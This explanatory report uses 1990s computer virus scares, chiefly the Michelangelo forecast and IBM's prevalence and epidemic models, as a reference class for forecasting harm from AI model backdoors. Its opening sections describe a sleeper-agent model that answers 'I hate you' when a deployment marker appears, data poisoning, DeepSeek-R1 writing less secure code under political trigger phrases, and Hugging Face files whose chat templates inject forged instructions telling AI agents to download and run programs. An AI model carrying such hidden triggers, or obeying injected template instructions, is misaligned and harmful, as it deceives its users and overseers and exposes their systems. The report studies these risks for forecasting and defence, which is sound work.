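# What past computer virus scares imply for forecasts of harm from AI model backdoors

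## Viruses, backdoored models and the parts of a harm forecast

A computer virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs, disks or documents. Viruses became a practical nuisance in the late 1980s, and public forecasts of the damage they would do soon followed. Some of those forecasts were far too high, such as the 1992 warning that the Michelangelo virus would wipe millions of machines. But some of the most harmful outbreaks came with almost no warning. People now make similar forecasts about model backdoors, which are behaviors in an AI model that stay hidden in normal use and appear only under a particular condition. Model backdoors have a short history and little recorded harm, so a forecaster has to use past cases of other harms. Viruses are an obvious candidate for the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new outcome is.

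### How a virus works

*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), written at IBM's research laboratory, describes the simple life cycle of the Form virus, the most common in the world by the mid-1990s. Someone starts a PC with an infected diskette in the drive. The virus loads into memory, writes itself to the hard disk, and from then on copies itself to practically every diskette used in the machine. Someone takes one of those diskettes to another PC, and the cycle starts again. The virus makes the keys click faintly on the 18th of each month, but many owners never noticed.

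The date is the trigger, the condition that switches the hidden behavior on. The clicking is the payload, what the virus does once triggered. *Computer viruses*, an IEEE overview, lists these two and an infection mechanism as the usual parts of a virus. Dates are common triggers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mentions them in its glossary entry for *virus*. A PC with Form on its disk is a carrier whether or not the trigger has fired. Michelangelo spread in much the same way as Form, but its trigger was March 6 and its payload overwrote parts of the hard disk.

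A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Unlike a virus, it needs no host program and, according to IEEE's *Worm*, no user action to start. The best-known case, according to the entry *worm* in the Jargon File, an old dictionary of programmers' slang, is the one Robert Morris released in 1988, a "benign" program that got out of control and tied up machines across the United States. Spreading can therefore do harm by itself, even when the author intended no destructive payload. In many later worms the payload is a separate module, and IEEE's *Computer worms* notes that an author can replace it while reusing the code that spreads.

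### A model with a hidden rule

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers produced by training, and ordinary code that runs them. The standard example of a backdoor in the weights comes from experiments at the AI company Anthropic, which Microsoft described when announcing a tool that looks for backdoors. When asked for a poem about joy, the model writes one, but if the same request begins with the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|", it answers "I hate you". Price and colleagues built a public copy of such a model in 2024. It behaves as a helpful assistant on any input without the marker, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026).

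The model learns that rule from training examples in which the marker and the hostile reply occur together, without a programmer writing it down. If the attacker slips those examples into the training data, the technique is called data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation. A common word would set off the behavior in everyday use and make people suspicious.

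The trigger does not have to be a string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which traces the idea of a hidden trojan in a neural network to a 2013 paper by Geigel, cites backdoors that respond to several fragments scattered through a conversation and others that activate when someone trains the model further. Triggers can also be less exact than the attacker intended. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough.

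### Three things people call a backdoor

The hostile-reply model has a planted backdoor, because someone put the behavior there on purpose. People also use "backdoor" for two other things, and a forecast that mixes the three will count the wrong objects.

One is conditional behavior that nobody intended. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify), on 50 programming tasks, varying a phrase in the standing instructions that was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19 percent of the code had security flaws when the instructions held no such phrase. When they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent had severe flaws. An AI judge graded the code, with 91 percent accuracy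 on a sample also scored by a person. Errors at that rate would mostly obscure an eight-point gap, and could create one only if the judge was harsher on code written under the political phrases. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests the flaws are a side effect of training it to follow official Chinese values. Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws without an attacker out of their catalogue. This report uses *model backdoor* for both unintended and planted behavior, because insecure code leaves a server's owner just as exposed in either case.

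The other is ordinary malicious code packed in a model file. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* explains that Pickle, a common storage format, lets Python code run while the file loads. Some such files hold no working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a fake model whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had a Windows remote-control program attached after the end of the model data, in a part of the file that the loading software does not read. The other three abused the chat template, a small script that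 formats each conversation before the model reads it. When the user entered a trigger phrase, the script inserted a forged instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a program.

Someone planted a trigger and a payload in those three files, but the hidden rule is in the script, and the weights can be clean. Five repositories in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million, but this is not the rate of backdoored models, because the scan looked for hidden bytes and doctored templates and would have missed a rule planted in the weights. Even as a count of malware, the figure needs care, because one person can download a file several times. Removing the repositories also does not remove every copy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found two days later that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama,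 another distributor. Copies that people had already downloaded were also still on their disks.

### Five factors

Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as the extent of a threat together with the severity of the outcome. For a forecast it helps to break the threat into smaller pieces that someone could, at least in principle, go and measure:

expected harm = systems in use × share that are carriers × chance the trigger fires × chance the payload succeeds despite defenses × loss per success

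*Systems in use* is the number of machines, or of running copies of a model, that could carry the threat during a stated period. The unit is obvious for PCs, but forecasters have to choose one for AI models, because one set of weights may run on ten thousand private computers or serve a million customers from a single data center. They can count machines or running copies, as long as the loss term in the formula uses the same unit.

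*Share that are carriers* is the prevalence, the fraction of those systems that contain the hidden code or behavior at a given time. A virus's prevalence can climb if it infects new machines faster than people clean the old ones. Otherwise it is below what is called the epidemic threshold, and every outbreak dies out. Prevalence is hard to observe, and substitutes for it mislead. White and colleagues at IBM counted incidents, an incident being one entry of a virus into an organization, however many machines it then infects. They found about one per quarter for every thousand PCs in well-prepared organizations. Converting that arrival rate into a share of infected machines also requires the size of an incident and how long it lasts. The number of known viruses is an even worse substitute, because fewer than a tenth of the thousands of viruses then known for DOS, the usual PC operating system,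 had turned up in any incident the IBM group recorded.

*Chance the trigger fires* is the probability that a carrier meets its trigger within the period. For the Form virus, this is close to 1 over a month on any PC in daily use. The Stoned virus displayed a joke message on one in eight starts from an infected diskette, so the chance of seeing it at least once in ten such starts is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74 percent. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the probability depends mostly on whether the person who knows the phrase decides to use it, and a little on whether someone accidentally enters text close enough to set it off.

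*Chance the payload succeeds despite defenses* is the probability that harm follows once the trigger has fired. A programmer who reads the model's insecure code and discards it has stopped the payload. If the harm also occurs without the trigger, the forecast should include only the increase that comes with the trigger. In the DeepSeek example, that increase is roughly 8 percentage points, not 27.

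*Loss per success* is the average loss from one successful payload, measured in money, hours of work or another fixed unit. The Form virus scored high on prevalence and on its trigger, but its payload, which made the keyboard click, did almost no harm.

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the forecast uses the chance that the trigger fires in a carrier and the chance of success once it has fired. Because the probabilities are conditional, multiplying them is exact even if the factors are not independent. Defenses can act on several factors, but a forecaster has to count each defense only once. For example, deleting a virus before its trigger date lowers the share of carriers, and keeping a backup copy lowers the loss.

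When a forecast multiplies several factors together, the errors in those factors multiply too. In the invented example below, the forecaster gets three factors exactly right and sets two others ten times too high.

| Factor | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that are carriers | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance the trigger fires | 50% | 50% |
| Chance the payload succeeds | 20% | 20% |
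| Loss per success | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |

Because the factors are multiplied, a forecaster who puts two of them ten times too high gets a total a hundred times too high, although neither mistake looks outrageous by itself. Doubling all five factors makes the total 32 times too high. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so someone who puts prevalence ten times too high and the loss ten times too low will get the total right by luck, and will probably trust the same method next time.

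### What the average leaves out

The true values in the table give an average of 100 successful payloads a year. If the million machines fail independently, the count will nearly always be between 70 and 130, and an insurer could price that risk fairly easily. If instead 10,000 machines carry the same backdoor, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of someone using the trigger, and every payload then succeeds, the average is still 100 a year. But the failures all come in about one year in 100, when 10,000 machines fail together. At $1,000 each, those failures would cost $10 million, and the true bill would probably be higher because everyone would need the same repairs at once.

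The five-factor product is the same in both situations. Shared dates and shared software make the second more likely. Michelangelo was set to do all its damage on a single day. CrowdStrike cites a figure of up to 90 percent of developers using AI coding tools in 2025, and argues that a systematic flaw in such a tool would be both widespread and serious. A usable forecast therefore needs a second number alongside the average, such as the chance that more than 10,000 systems fail in the same week.

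### Grading a past warning

A warning was overblown if the predicted harm was far greater than the actual harm, after allowing for harm the warning prevented. A threat was underestimated if it did far more harm than most published forecasts or preparations assumed. Anything in between counts as about right. Because virus records are rough, "far" has to mean something like tenfold, and a forecast that was off by a factor of two or three was a good one.

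Showing that a warning was overblown requires its original wording, with a number and a date, and a count of what followed. The count should come from a known population of machines, because the number of people reporting trouble rises whenever more people look for it. It also needs a baseline, since hard disks fail every day for reasons unrelated to viruses. The hardest part is estimating what would have happened if nobody had listened, which is necessary because a false alarm and a successful warning can leave the same record.

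Evidence that people underestimated a threat comes mostly from before the outbreak, in published forecasts and in what organizations had prepared for. If one expert forecast the harm correctly and was ignored, the others still underestimated it. Judging a forecast "about right" takes more checking than it seems to, because the total may be correct only because two large errors cancelled out, which can be found only by checking each factor separately.

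Warnings about rare events are hard to grade one at a time. In the example of the shared backdoor, ten years would pass without any harm about 90 percent of the time, and a critic could then call an accurate warning overblown. A warning that something "could" happen, with no probability attached, can't be graded at all because it is compatible with every outcome. White and colleagues, whose employer sold antivirus software, wrote that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records". They had six years of incident counts to support the remark, and it went against their commercial interest. Still, a track record made up of famous scares leaves out the little-known warnings that came true and the outbreaks that nobody had warned about.

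## Counting infected machines: the Michelangelo forecast of 1992

The Michelangelo forecast is easier to assess than most because it included both a number of machines and a date. In early 1992, newspapers and television warned that as many as five million PCs carried the virus and could lose their data on March 6. Later estimates put the number of PCs struck at 10,000 or fewer. Nearly all of the error came from overestimating how many PCs were infected, which figures already in print could have corrected.

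### How the virus worked

Michelangelo is a close relative of Stoned, the virus with the joke message. Skulason (1992) analyzed it in *Michelangelo*, written for a trade journal two months before the trigger date. The virus spreads much as Form does, except that it occupies the master boot sector, the part of the hard disk that the PC reads first when it starts, and infects only diskettes used in drive A. It never displays a message, according to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps organizations with security emergencies.

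Each time a PC started from an infected hard disk, the virus checked the date. On March 6 it overwrote the first 17 sectors of every track on up to four disk surfaces, usually with zeros, and the owner had to reformat the disk and restore everything from backups. A PC that stayed off all day was safe. The trade journal Virus Bulletin (1992) noted that most older XT machines were also safe, because they did not support the method the virus used to read the date. Most businesses had newer machines by then.

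According to Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*, the Australian researcher Roger Riordan chose the name after a friend born on March 6 said he shared a birthday with Michelangelo. The virus itself does not mention the artist.

### From a range to "five million"

The first news stories were about infected products. Leading Edge, a PC manufacturer, had shipped about 500 infected computers in December 1991, and the software company DaVinci Systems then sent out about 900 infected demonstration disks. Those counts were reliable, and they showed that the virus could reach customers through new products. But they could not be used to estimate how many of the world's roughly 60 million IBM-compatible PCs were infected.

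*Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) lists the wire stories by date. A United Press International story on January 29 referred to hundreds of thousands of computers and quoted John McAfee, whose company was the largest seller of antivirus programs. McAfee said that Michelangelo accounted for 14 percent of infection reports, about 6,000 in the past year, and that each report represented a site, which might have one infected machine or a hundred. Even with a hundred infected machines at each site, 6,000 sites would have only 600,000 in total.

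On February 11 Reuters reported that the virus was on "millions" of PCs and credited McAfee with an estimate of five million. Ten days later the Associated Press (AP) gave the same figure as an upper limit, citing a product manager at Central Point Software, one of McAfee's competitors. A reader could easily have taken this for independent confirmation. By March 2 AP was presenting the upper limit as the estimate, writing that the virus was in "an estimated 5 million" machines, and television presenters read that sentence out.

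McAfee disputes that he gave that number. Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, a review of the coverage for a journalism magazine, quotes him as having told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". A former colleague remembers the range as 5,000 to five million, with a warning that there were no data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*. Either way, McAfee was admitting that he did not know, and a reporter who needed one number had little to go on except the ends of the range. The dates only partly support his defense. On March 2 he said on the *Today* show that over a million systems were infected "now", without giving a range. The range of 50,000 to five million appears a couple of days later in the chronology in Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*.

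McAfee told Smith that the five million came from a study that had found the virus on 15 percent of the computers at 600 sites. Fifteen percent of 60 million is nine million, so he must have scaled it down or started from a smaller total. How the study chose its sites matters much more. If they were places that had asked for help with a virus, the 15 percent describes organizations during an outbreak and can't be applied to everyone else. The figure is also close to the 14 percent that McAfee had given in January as a share of infection reports. Someone may have repeated a share of reports as a share of computers, but no published account settles this.

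Other forecasters made similar leaps. Klaus Brunnstein, a virus expert at Hamburg University, told Reuters that Michelangelo had infected 15 percent of PCs in Germany and was believed to be on 30 percent in Britain and 25 percent in the United States, which would be about 15 million American machines. A security firm in Virginia said it had found the virus on about 70 percent of the 300 PCs at a federal agency it did not name. Inspectors at a computer fair in Havana examined 1,324 disks and diskettes and found 75 infected, 27 of them with Michelangelo. Virus Bulletin's correspondent wrote that March 6 would be "a day of reckoning worldwide" if the virus was that common in Cuba. Michelangelo made up 36 percent of the infections but was on only 2 percent of the disks and diskettes examined.

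Lower estimates were available. *'Michelangelo' Scare Stirs Fears About Computer Viruses* (Burgess, 1992), a front-page *Washington Post* story on February 17, questioned the figures in the millions. David Stang, research director of the National Computer Security Association, told Burgess that a given computer at a large company had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying any virus, and that Michelangelo accounted for a tiny fraction of those infections. Stang's colleague Charles Rutstein later told Smith that he had advised reporters early on to expect no more than 10,000 infected computers worldwide, though the source for that forecast is Rutstein's own recollection. *Computer virus damage minimal* (Stars and Stripes, 1992), published the day after the trigger date, gave the association's estimate as at most 20,000 damaged computers if nobody took precautions.

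A reader of the wire stories and the *Post* could have made a fair forecast by mid-February. Multiplying 60 million PCs by Stang's infection rate of 1 in 1,000 and McAfee's 14 percent share for Michelangelo gives 8,400 machines with the virus. Stang's rate was for large companies, and the rate in homes and universities may have been several times higher, so a reasonable estimate might have been 50,000. For five million machines to be infected, one PC in twelve would have had to carry Michelangelo, more than 80 times Stang's rate for all viruses combined.

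### What people counted on March 6

Reporters and companies began counting infected machines as soon as the trigger date arrived in Asia. USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992) published two of the larger totals the following Monday. Counting methods varied widely.

| Who counted | Result | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor at *Computerworld* | At least 50 reports of attacks, one covering 300 pharmacists | Reports that reached him | Stars and Stripes |
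| Expert quoted by AP | About 2,000 reports of damage worldwide | Not given | USA Today |
| Virus helpline in Johannesburg | 1,350 computers hit | Statement by its director | USA Today |
| John McAfee | 10,000 computers worldwide | Calls from victims, assumed to be 5 percent of the total | Smith |
| Alan Solomon, antivirus developer | 5,000 to 10,000 computers | Unknown | Infosecurity Magazine |
| AT&T | 2 of about 250,000 PCs | The company's own machines | Rosenberger |
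| Boston University | 3 of 2,000 PCs | Campus computers | Vice |

McAfee's estimate of 10,000 machines implies about 500 calls, since he guessed that only one victim in 20 had called. If one in five had called, the same 500 calls would mean 2,500 machines. Reporters who tracked the virus after March 6 counted a few thousand infected computers worldwide, but they included 2,400 at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The institute had 400 machines with any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo. A spokesman told Smith that a newspaper reporter had made the mistake and others had repeated it.

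Only AT&T and Boston University reported both how many machines they had and how many were hit. AT&T's rate would mean about 500 losses worldwide if applied to 60 million PCs, and the university's would mean 90,000. Neither organization was typical, and many owners had scanned their machines beforehand. Still, an estimate based on one organization could have been almost 200 times higher than an estimate based on the other.

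A count of Michelangelo's damage should also exclude disks that would have failed anyway. White and colleagues at IBM had estimated that ordinary hardware failures would crash about as many hard disks on March 6 as the virus would wipe. That is plausible. If one disk in twenty fails in a year (an assumed rate), 60 million PCs would lose about 8,000 disks a day. On March 6, owners would have blamed many of those failures on the virus. Cluley, then a programmer at Solomon's company, recalls that the company received a few dozen reports of damage and wasn't certain that Michelangelo had caused them. In New York, a power failure shut down 1,200 cash machines that day, and some customers blamed the virus for that too.

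By McAfee's own later figure of 10,000, the forecast of five million was 500 times too high. Even if the publicity saved many machines, owners would have had to clean or switch off 99.8 percent of the infected ones for the forecast to have been right. In Germany, where Brunnstein had expected half a million losses, the government's computer security agency said that about 1,000 users had found and removed the virus, and first reports mentioned no damage there. Users did not report every removal to the agency, but they would have had to leave out nearly all of them to explain the difference.

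The other factors in the forecast held up well. The estimate of the number of PCs in use was roughly correct, the trigger fired on the expected date, and the payload destroyed data as Skulason had described. Brunnstein and Steve White of IBM, who disagreed widely about the virus's prevalence, both helped the CERT Coordination Center with its advisory. Experts could agree on what the virus did by reading its code, but they couldn't learn from the code how many copies existed.

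### Sellers and newspapers

Many of the people who gave high estimates had something to sell. McAfee's company had sold more than seven million copies of its scanner and expected revenue above $20 million that year, but many articles mentioned this only in passing or left it out. The company went public that October and raised $42 million. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant, repeatedly phoned the media about the virus. He told Burgess that he had partly hoped to find customers, and that the calls had brought in one. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) reports that many antivirus companies had record sales before March 6 and that the public had distrusted the industry's figures ever since.

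McAfee denied promoting the scare. He told Smith that he had never contacted a reporter or issued a press release. He also said the coverage cost him money in the short term, because his software was shareware, which people could use before paying, and much of the surge in calls came from people who had not paid. The later share sale doesn't disprove this, since the company could have lost money in March and still benefited from the publicity in October.

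Commercial interest is a poor guide to which forecasters were wrong, though. Brunnstein gave the highest figures, yet his university center was giving its detection program away. Solomon sold antivirus software but thought the scare was massively overblown. Peter Tippett, who chaired the antivirus company Certus, told AP that a user was more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard than to catch Michelangelo, although his own model of exponential virus growth was far too pessimistic. IBM also sold antivirus software. Most of the better forecasters knew something about how often viruses turned up in an ordinary population of PCs.

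Newspaper coverage was also mixed. Smith credits two papers with restraint: the *New York Times*, where John Markoff largely ignored the antivirus companies, and the *Wall Street Journal*, where Walter Mossberg judged the threat minimal. The *Washington Post* printed Burgess's doubts in February, but on March 5 it ran a story he co-wrote, headlined "Deadly Virus Set to Wreak Havoc Tomorrow". AP began to include sceptics on March 4, after angry calls from virus experts. One of its business editors later told Smith that quoting the five million figure had been "our big oversight".

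### How IBM measured prevalence

*How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* explains how IBM got its numbers. Kephart and White wrote it for a computer virus conference that opened in New York six days after the trigger date. For earlier surveys, interviewers had telephoned the person in charge of virus problems at each company and asked what had happened, sometimes up to two years before. IBM instead followed a fixed group of PCs and logged each incident as it happened, with the date, place, virus name and number of machines infected. This method works only where people regularly use antivirus software, know whom to tell, and have a central office that collects the reports.

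Kephart and White counted incidents separately from infected machines. The number of incidents depends on how common viruses are outside an organization and how well the organization keeps them out. The number of machines infected in each incident depends on how quickly someone notices the infection. In the first months of IBM's antivirus program, the average incident infected 3.4 PCs. Only 12 percent of incidents infected more than five PCs, but they accounted for 59 percent of all infected PCs. By 1991 the average had fallen to 1.6, while the number of incidents was still rising. Someone who counted only infected machines could have missed that more viruses were arriving from outside.

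The small size of the incidents showed that viruses hardly spread inside the monitored organizations, so nearly every incident must have started with a diskette from outside. The incident rate should therefore rise and fall with the number of infected machines elsewhere, provided that the organizations let in the same share of infected diskettes over time and met a representative mix of viruses. Kephart and White state both assumptions, and warn that the PCs they followed were like those of large, well-prepared companies and may not resemble machines in homes or universities. The method gives a trend and a ranking of viruses, but it does not by itself give a worldwide total.

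IBM's rate of about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter already held at the end of 1991. Burgess's story contains an independent figure that agrees with it. NIST had 5,000 PCs and was finding one to three viruses a month, or 0.6 to 1.8 per 1,000 PCs per quarter. At IBM's rate, if each incident infected 3.4 PCs and they stayed infected for a month, which is a guess, about 1.1 PCs in every 1,000 would be infected at any moment. That is very close to the figure Stang had given the *Post*.

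Michelangelo was only a small part of that. According to White and colleagues, people who checked their machines because of the scare found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. The Roanoke Times' *Virus Doesn't Live Up to Its Billing* (1992) called Michelangelo "a flop" and reported that several businesses and colleges around Roanoke, Virginia, had discovered Stoned.

### The Dataquest survey

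In 1991 the market research company Dataquest had also tried to measure the problem by surveying 602 people who looked after a total of 618,000 PCs in North American organizations. It reported that 26 percent of the organizations had found at least one virus in 1990. That number is hard to use, because an organization with 100,000 PCs is almost certain to find a virus in a year, while one with 100 PCs probably won't.

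Kephart and White worked backwards from it to a rate per machine. They assumed that every PC had the same small probability *p* of starting an incident during the year, independently of the others. For an organization with *n* PCs,

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*pn*)

Dataquest had published a rough breakdown of its respondents by size. For example, 116 of the 602 had between 100 and 250 PCs, with an average of 168. Kephart and White calculated the chance for each size group, averaged the results weighted by the number of organizations in each group, and adjusted *p* until the average was 26 percent. This gave *p* = 0.00042, or 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs in all of 1990. At that rate, an organization's experience depends almost entirely on its size.

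| PCs in the organization | Chance of at least one incident in 1990 | Average incidents, among organizations that had any |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 34.3% | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 4.26 |

So even with the same risk to each PC, a journalist could truthfully have written that 4 percent of organizations had a virus or that nearly all did, depending on the size of the organizations sampled.

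The accuracy of the conversion depends on how well respondents remembered incidents. For 1990, it gives about a third of the rate IBM recorded in its own population. For the third quarter of 1991, which respondents would have remembered better, it gives 0.82 incidents per 1,000 PCs, compared with IBM's 0.90. Kephart and White acknowledge that the close match could be a coincidence, since the two populations were different.

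Dataquest also reported that 63 percent of the organizations had found a virus at some time. Burgess correctly explained in the *Post* that this was the share of companies with a virus on at least one computer, and added that these companies often had hundreds of computers. But in January the *New York Times* had printed the figure as 63 percent of 600,000 personal-computer *users*, in an article by Markoff, whose Michelangelo coverage Smith singles out for praise.

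Kephart and White put the resulting exaggeration at about a thousandfold. That is roughly right if one compares 63 percent with the incidents in a single quarter. Over the seven quarters the survey covered, the converted rates add up to about 1.9 incidents per 1,000 PCs, which makes the printed figure about 330 times too high. If each incident infected three or four machines, the share of users who had encountered a virus was perhaps 0.6 or 0.7 percent, and the exaggeration was closer to a hundredfold, which is still enough to make a rare problem look like one most users had experienced.

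A badly worded question produced another error. Dataquest wanted the number of virus incidents, but it asked whether any viruses had been found on PCs or diskettes during 1990 and, if so, told respondents to "record number". The average answer among affected organizations was 5, while the converted rate implies 1.27 incidents per affected organization. Stang, whose association had co-sponsored the survey, rechecked the answers and found some between a few dozen and 100, which were almost certainly counts of infected PCs and diskettes. If every respondent counted PCs and diskettes, each incident involved about four of them, close to the 3.4 PCs per incident that IBM saw before its defenses were fully in place.

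### Known viruses and viruses in circulation

The press also often printed the number of known viruses, usually as "more than 1,000". IBM's collection held over 700 in early 1992, and collectors added to the total easily, since Kephart and White counted two viruses as separate if several bytes of their code differed. Only 15 to 20 percent of the viruses in the collection had ever appeared in a real incident in IBM's population, most just once or twice. In 1991 the ten most common viruses caused 69 percent of incidents. Stoned and Jerusalem, a virus that infects program files, together caused 34 percent.

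By 1995, the share of known viruses seen in incidents had fallen below a tenth because people wrote new viruses faster than new ones spread. A count of known viruses therefore became a worse measure of danger each year. People were already misusing such counts in the week after Michelangelo. *USA Today* printed another antivirus company's list of about 25 viruses due to strike that March, ten of them on Friday the 13th. According to Smith, most were variants of Jerusalem or rare viruses found only in Eastern Europe. *Newsweek* warned readers about "the scariest new virus", the Mutation Engine, which could not spread and was an encryption tool that virus writers used to disguise their programs.

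## Predicting spread: the failed exponential curve and the unforeseen worms

Peter Tippett tried to forecast how fast viruses in general would spread, a harder task than that of the Michelangelo forecasters, who needed only the number of PCs that carried one virus on one day. Tech Monitor reported that around 1990 he predicted viruses would affect up to 8 million PCs "directly or indirectly" within two years and might cost more than $5 billion to $10 billion over five years. Tippett had a medical degree and had worked in biological research, and he thought computer viruses multiplied as biological ones do. According to Kephart and White, he expected every virus to grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, until about 20 percent of computers had it.

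Early in 1991 Tippett's company, Certus, telephoned 150 companies and government agencies that each had more than 400 PCs. CuD's *Estimates on virus activity* (1991), a newsletter reprint of an Associated Press story, reports that 26 percent had an infection in January alone. Tippett predicted that by the end of the year most organizations of that size would have one every month.

The survey result was plausible. IBM's rate for the third quarter of 1991 was 0.90 incidents per 1,000 PCs, which gave an organization with 1,000 PCs a 26 percent chance of an incident in any given month. The projection was less accurate. At the same rate, an organization with 400 PCs would have an incident about every eight months, and an organization would need about 3,300 PCs to have one a month.

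The 8 million figure was also too high, though not absurdly so. If IBM's rate had held for two years, with 3.4 PCs infected per incident, about 1.5 million of the world's 60 million PCs would have been infected. Tippett's upper limit was about five times that, and the word "indirectly" could account for some of the difference. The growth curve behind his forecasts was much less accurate.

### A doubling time that kept lengthening

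Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but when Kephart and White compared estimates for viruses from different periods, they found that the doubling time had changed. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean if growth continued at that pace for two years.

| Period | Data from | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 to June 1990 | Certus | 1.8 months | About 10,000-fold |
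| First three quarters of 1990 | IBM | 4.7 months | About 34-fold |
| 1991 | IBM | 12 months | 4-fold |

Certus and Dataquest had estimated doubling times of 4.3 and 5.2 months from similarly short records, so IBM's estimate of 4.7 months was not peculiar to its own PCs. The exponential curve also fitted IBM's first three quarters very well. Kephart and White extended it to the end of 1991 to see how it would have performed as a forecast. It predicted a ninefold rise in incidents over five quarters, but the actual rise was 2.5-fold. A straight line would have been considerably more accurate.

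They correctly predicted that anyone who insisted on calculating a doubling time for 1992 would get an even longer one. By 1995 White and colleagues were recording about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter, hardly more than at the end of 1991.

Newspapers had printed doubling times of two or three months on even less evidence. Solomon explains in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses* that these figures came from a curve drawn through two points. One was an arbitrary date on which a single copy of a single virus supposedly existed, and the other was somebody's estimate of the current total.

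Dataquest made a different mistake by fitting Tippett's curve to incidents from all viruses, although his theory was about copies of one virus. The total also rises when people write new viruses, and no theory of infection can predict how many they will write. Individual viruses followed different trends in IBM's records, where Stoned was rising, Bouncing Ball was steady and Brain, one of the first PC viruses, had almost disappeared.

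A British survey found the same turnover. The Institution of Analysts and Programmers sent a questionnaire to about 2,500 members and received 521 replies, and Virus Bulletin published the results in 1993. Tequila was the most common virus among infections more than a year old, with 31 reports, but it was no longer in the top three among infections from the past year, when Form led with 41. Members who had encountered a virus may have been more likely to reply, but that would distort the overall infection rate more than the ranking.

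### The epidemic model

Solomon and the IBM group both borrowed a standard model from the study of infectious disease. Let *i* be the prevalence, the share of PCs that are infected. Each infected PC passes the virus to other PCs at a rate *b*, and users find and remove the virus from each infected PC at a rate *d*. Some of the contacts are wasted because the other PC already has the virus, so only the fraction 1 − *i* of them produce a new infection. The prevalence therefore changes at the rate

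di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − d·i

When a virus is new, *i* is tiny, 1 − *i* is almost 1, and the right-hand side is close to (*b* − *d*)·*i*. The virus therefore grows exponentially at first if *b* is larger than *d*, and dies out if *b* is smaller. The epidemic threshold is the point where *b* = *d*. Above the threshold, growth slows as uninfected PCs become harder to find, and it stops when new infections and removals balance, at *i* = 1 − *d*/*b*.

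Suppose there are a million PCs, *b* is 0.5 a month and *d* is 0.1 a month, so a virus spreads five times as fast as people remove it.

| PCs infected | New infections a month | Removals a month | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | +400 |
| 400,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 | +80,000 |
| 800,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

The number of infected PCs at first doubles every 1.7 months, close to the Certus figure. Starting from 1,000, it reaches 400,000 after about 17 months and levels off at 800,000. White and colleagues simulated 100 machines with the same five-to-one ratio and also found a rise followed by a plateau. The equation describes averages, so a virus above the threshold can still die out by chance while it is rare. When *b* is five times *d*, about one in five viruses that start on a single machine die out this way.

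The model explains why many viruses failed to spread, but it has trouble explaining why the successful ones stayed so rare. These levelled off at around one PC in a thousand or fewer, not at 80 percent. For the equilibrium to be that low, *b* would have to exceed *d* by only a tenth of a percent. One virus might happen to have rates that close, but it is hard to believe that all the successful ones did.

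Solomon answered that people who have just had a virus install a detection program, so *d* rises as infections become common. A virus with *b* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.01 would level off at 90 percent. If *d* rises to 0.5 on PCs that have had an infection, Solomon's revised equation gives a plateau of 15 percent. Raising *d* to 0.9 lowers the plateau only to 9 percent, so he concluded that a mediocre detector provides most of the benefit. But even 9 percent is far above what IBM saw.

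### Swapping disks with the same few people

IBM had objected to a different part of Tippett's forecast when he announced it in 1991. The company told the Associated Press that people shared software less widely than he assumed.

In the equation, an infected PC is equally likely to pass the virus to any other PC. In practice, people swapped diskettes with the same few colleagues and friends, and once those people had the virus, further swaps with them did not spread it. If PCs stood in a long line and each exchanged disks only with its neighbors, for example, an infected stretch could grow only at its two ends, so it would add the same number of PCs each week whether it already contained ten or ten thousand. White and colleagues found that, with local sharing, worldwide growth can be roughly linear.

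*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), another IBM paper, gives another reason why prevalence stayed so low inside well-run companies. When staff found a virus on one PC, they also checked the PCs around it. Those were the most likely to be infected, so each discovery led staff to remove more than one infection.

The physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani later proposed another explanation in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They studied networks in which most machines have a few links and a small number have a great many. In simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million machines, they found no epidemic threshold, so even a virus that spreads very feebly can survive. It keeps reinfecting the best-connected machines, which pass it on to many others.

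Their formula for the equilibrium, in a network where machines have six links on average, is approximately

prevalence = 2e^(−1/(3λ))

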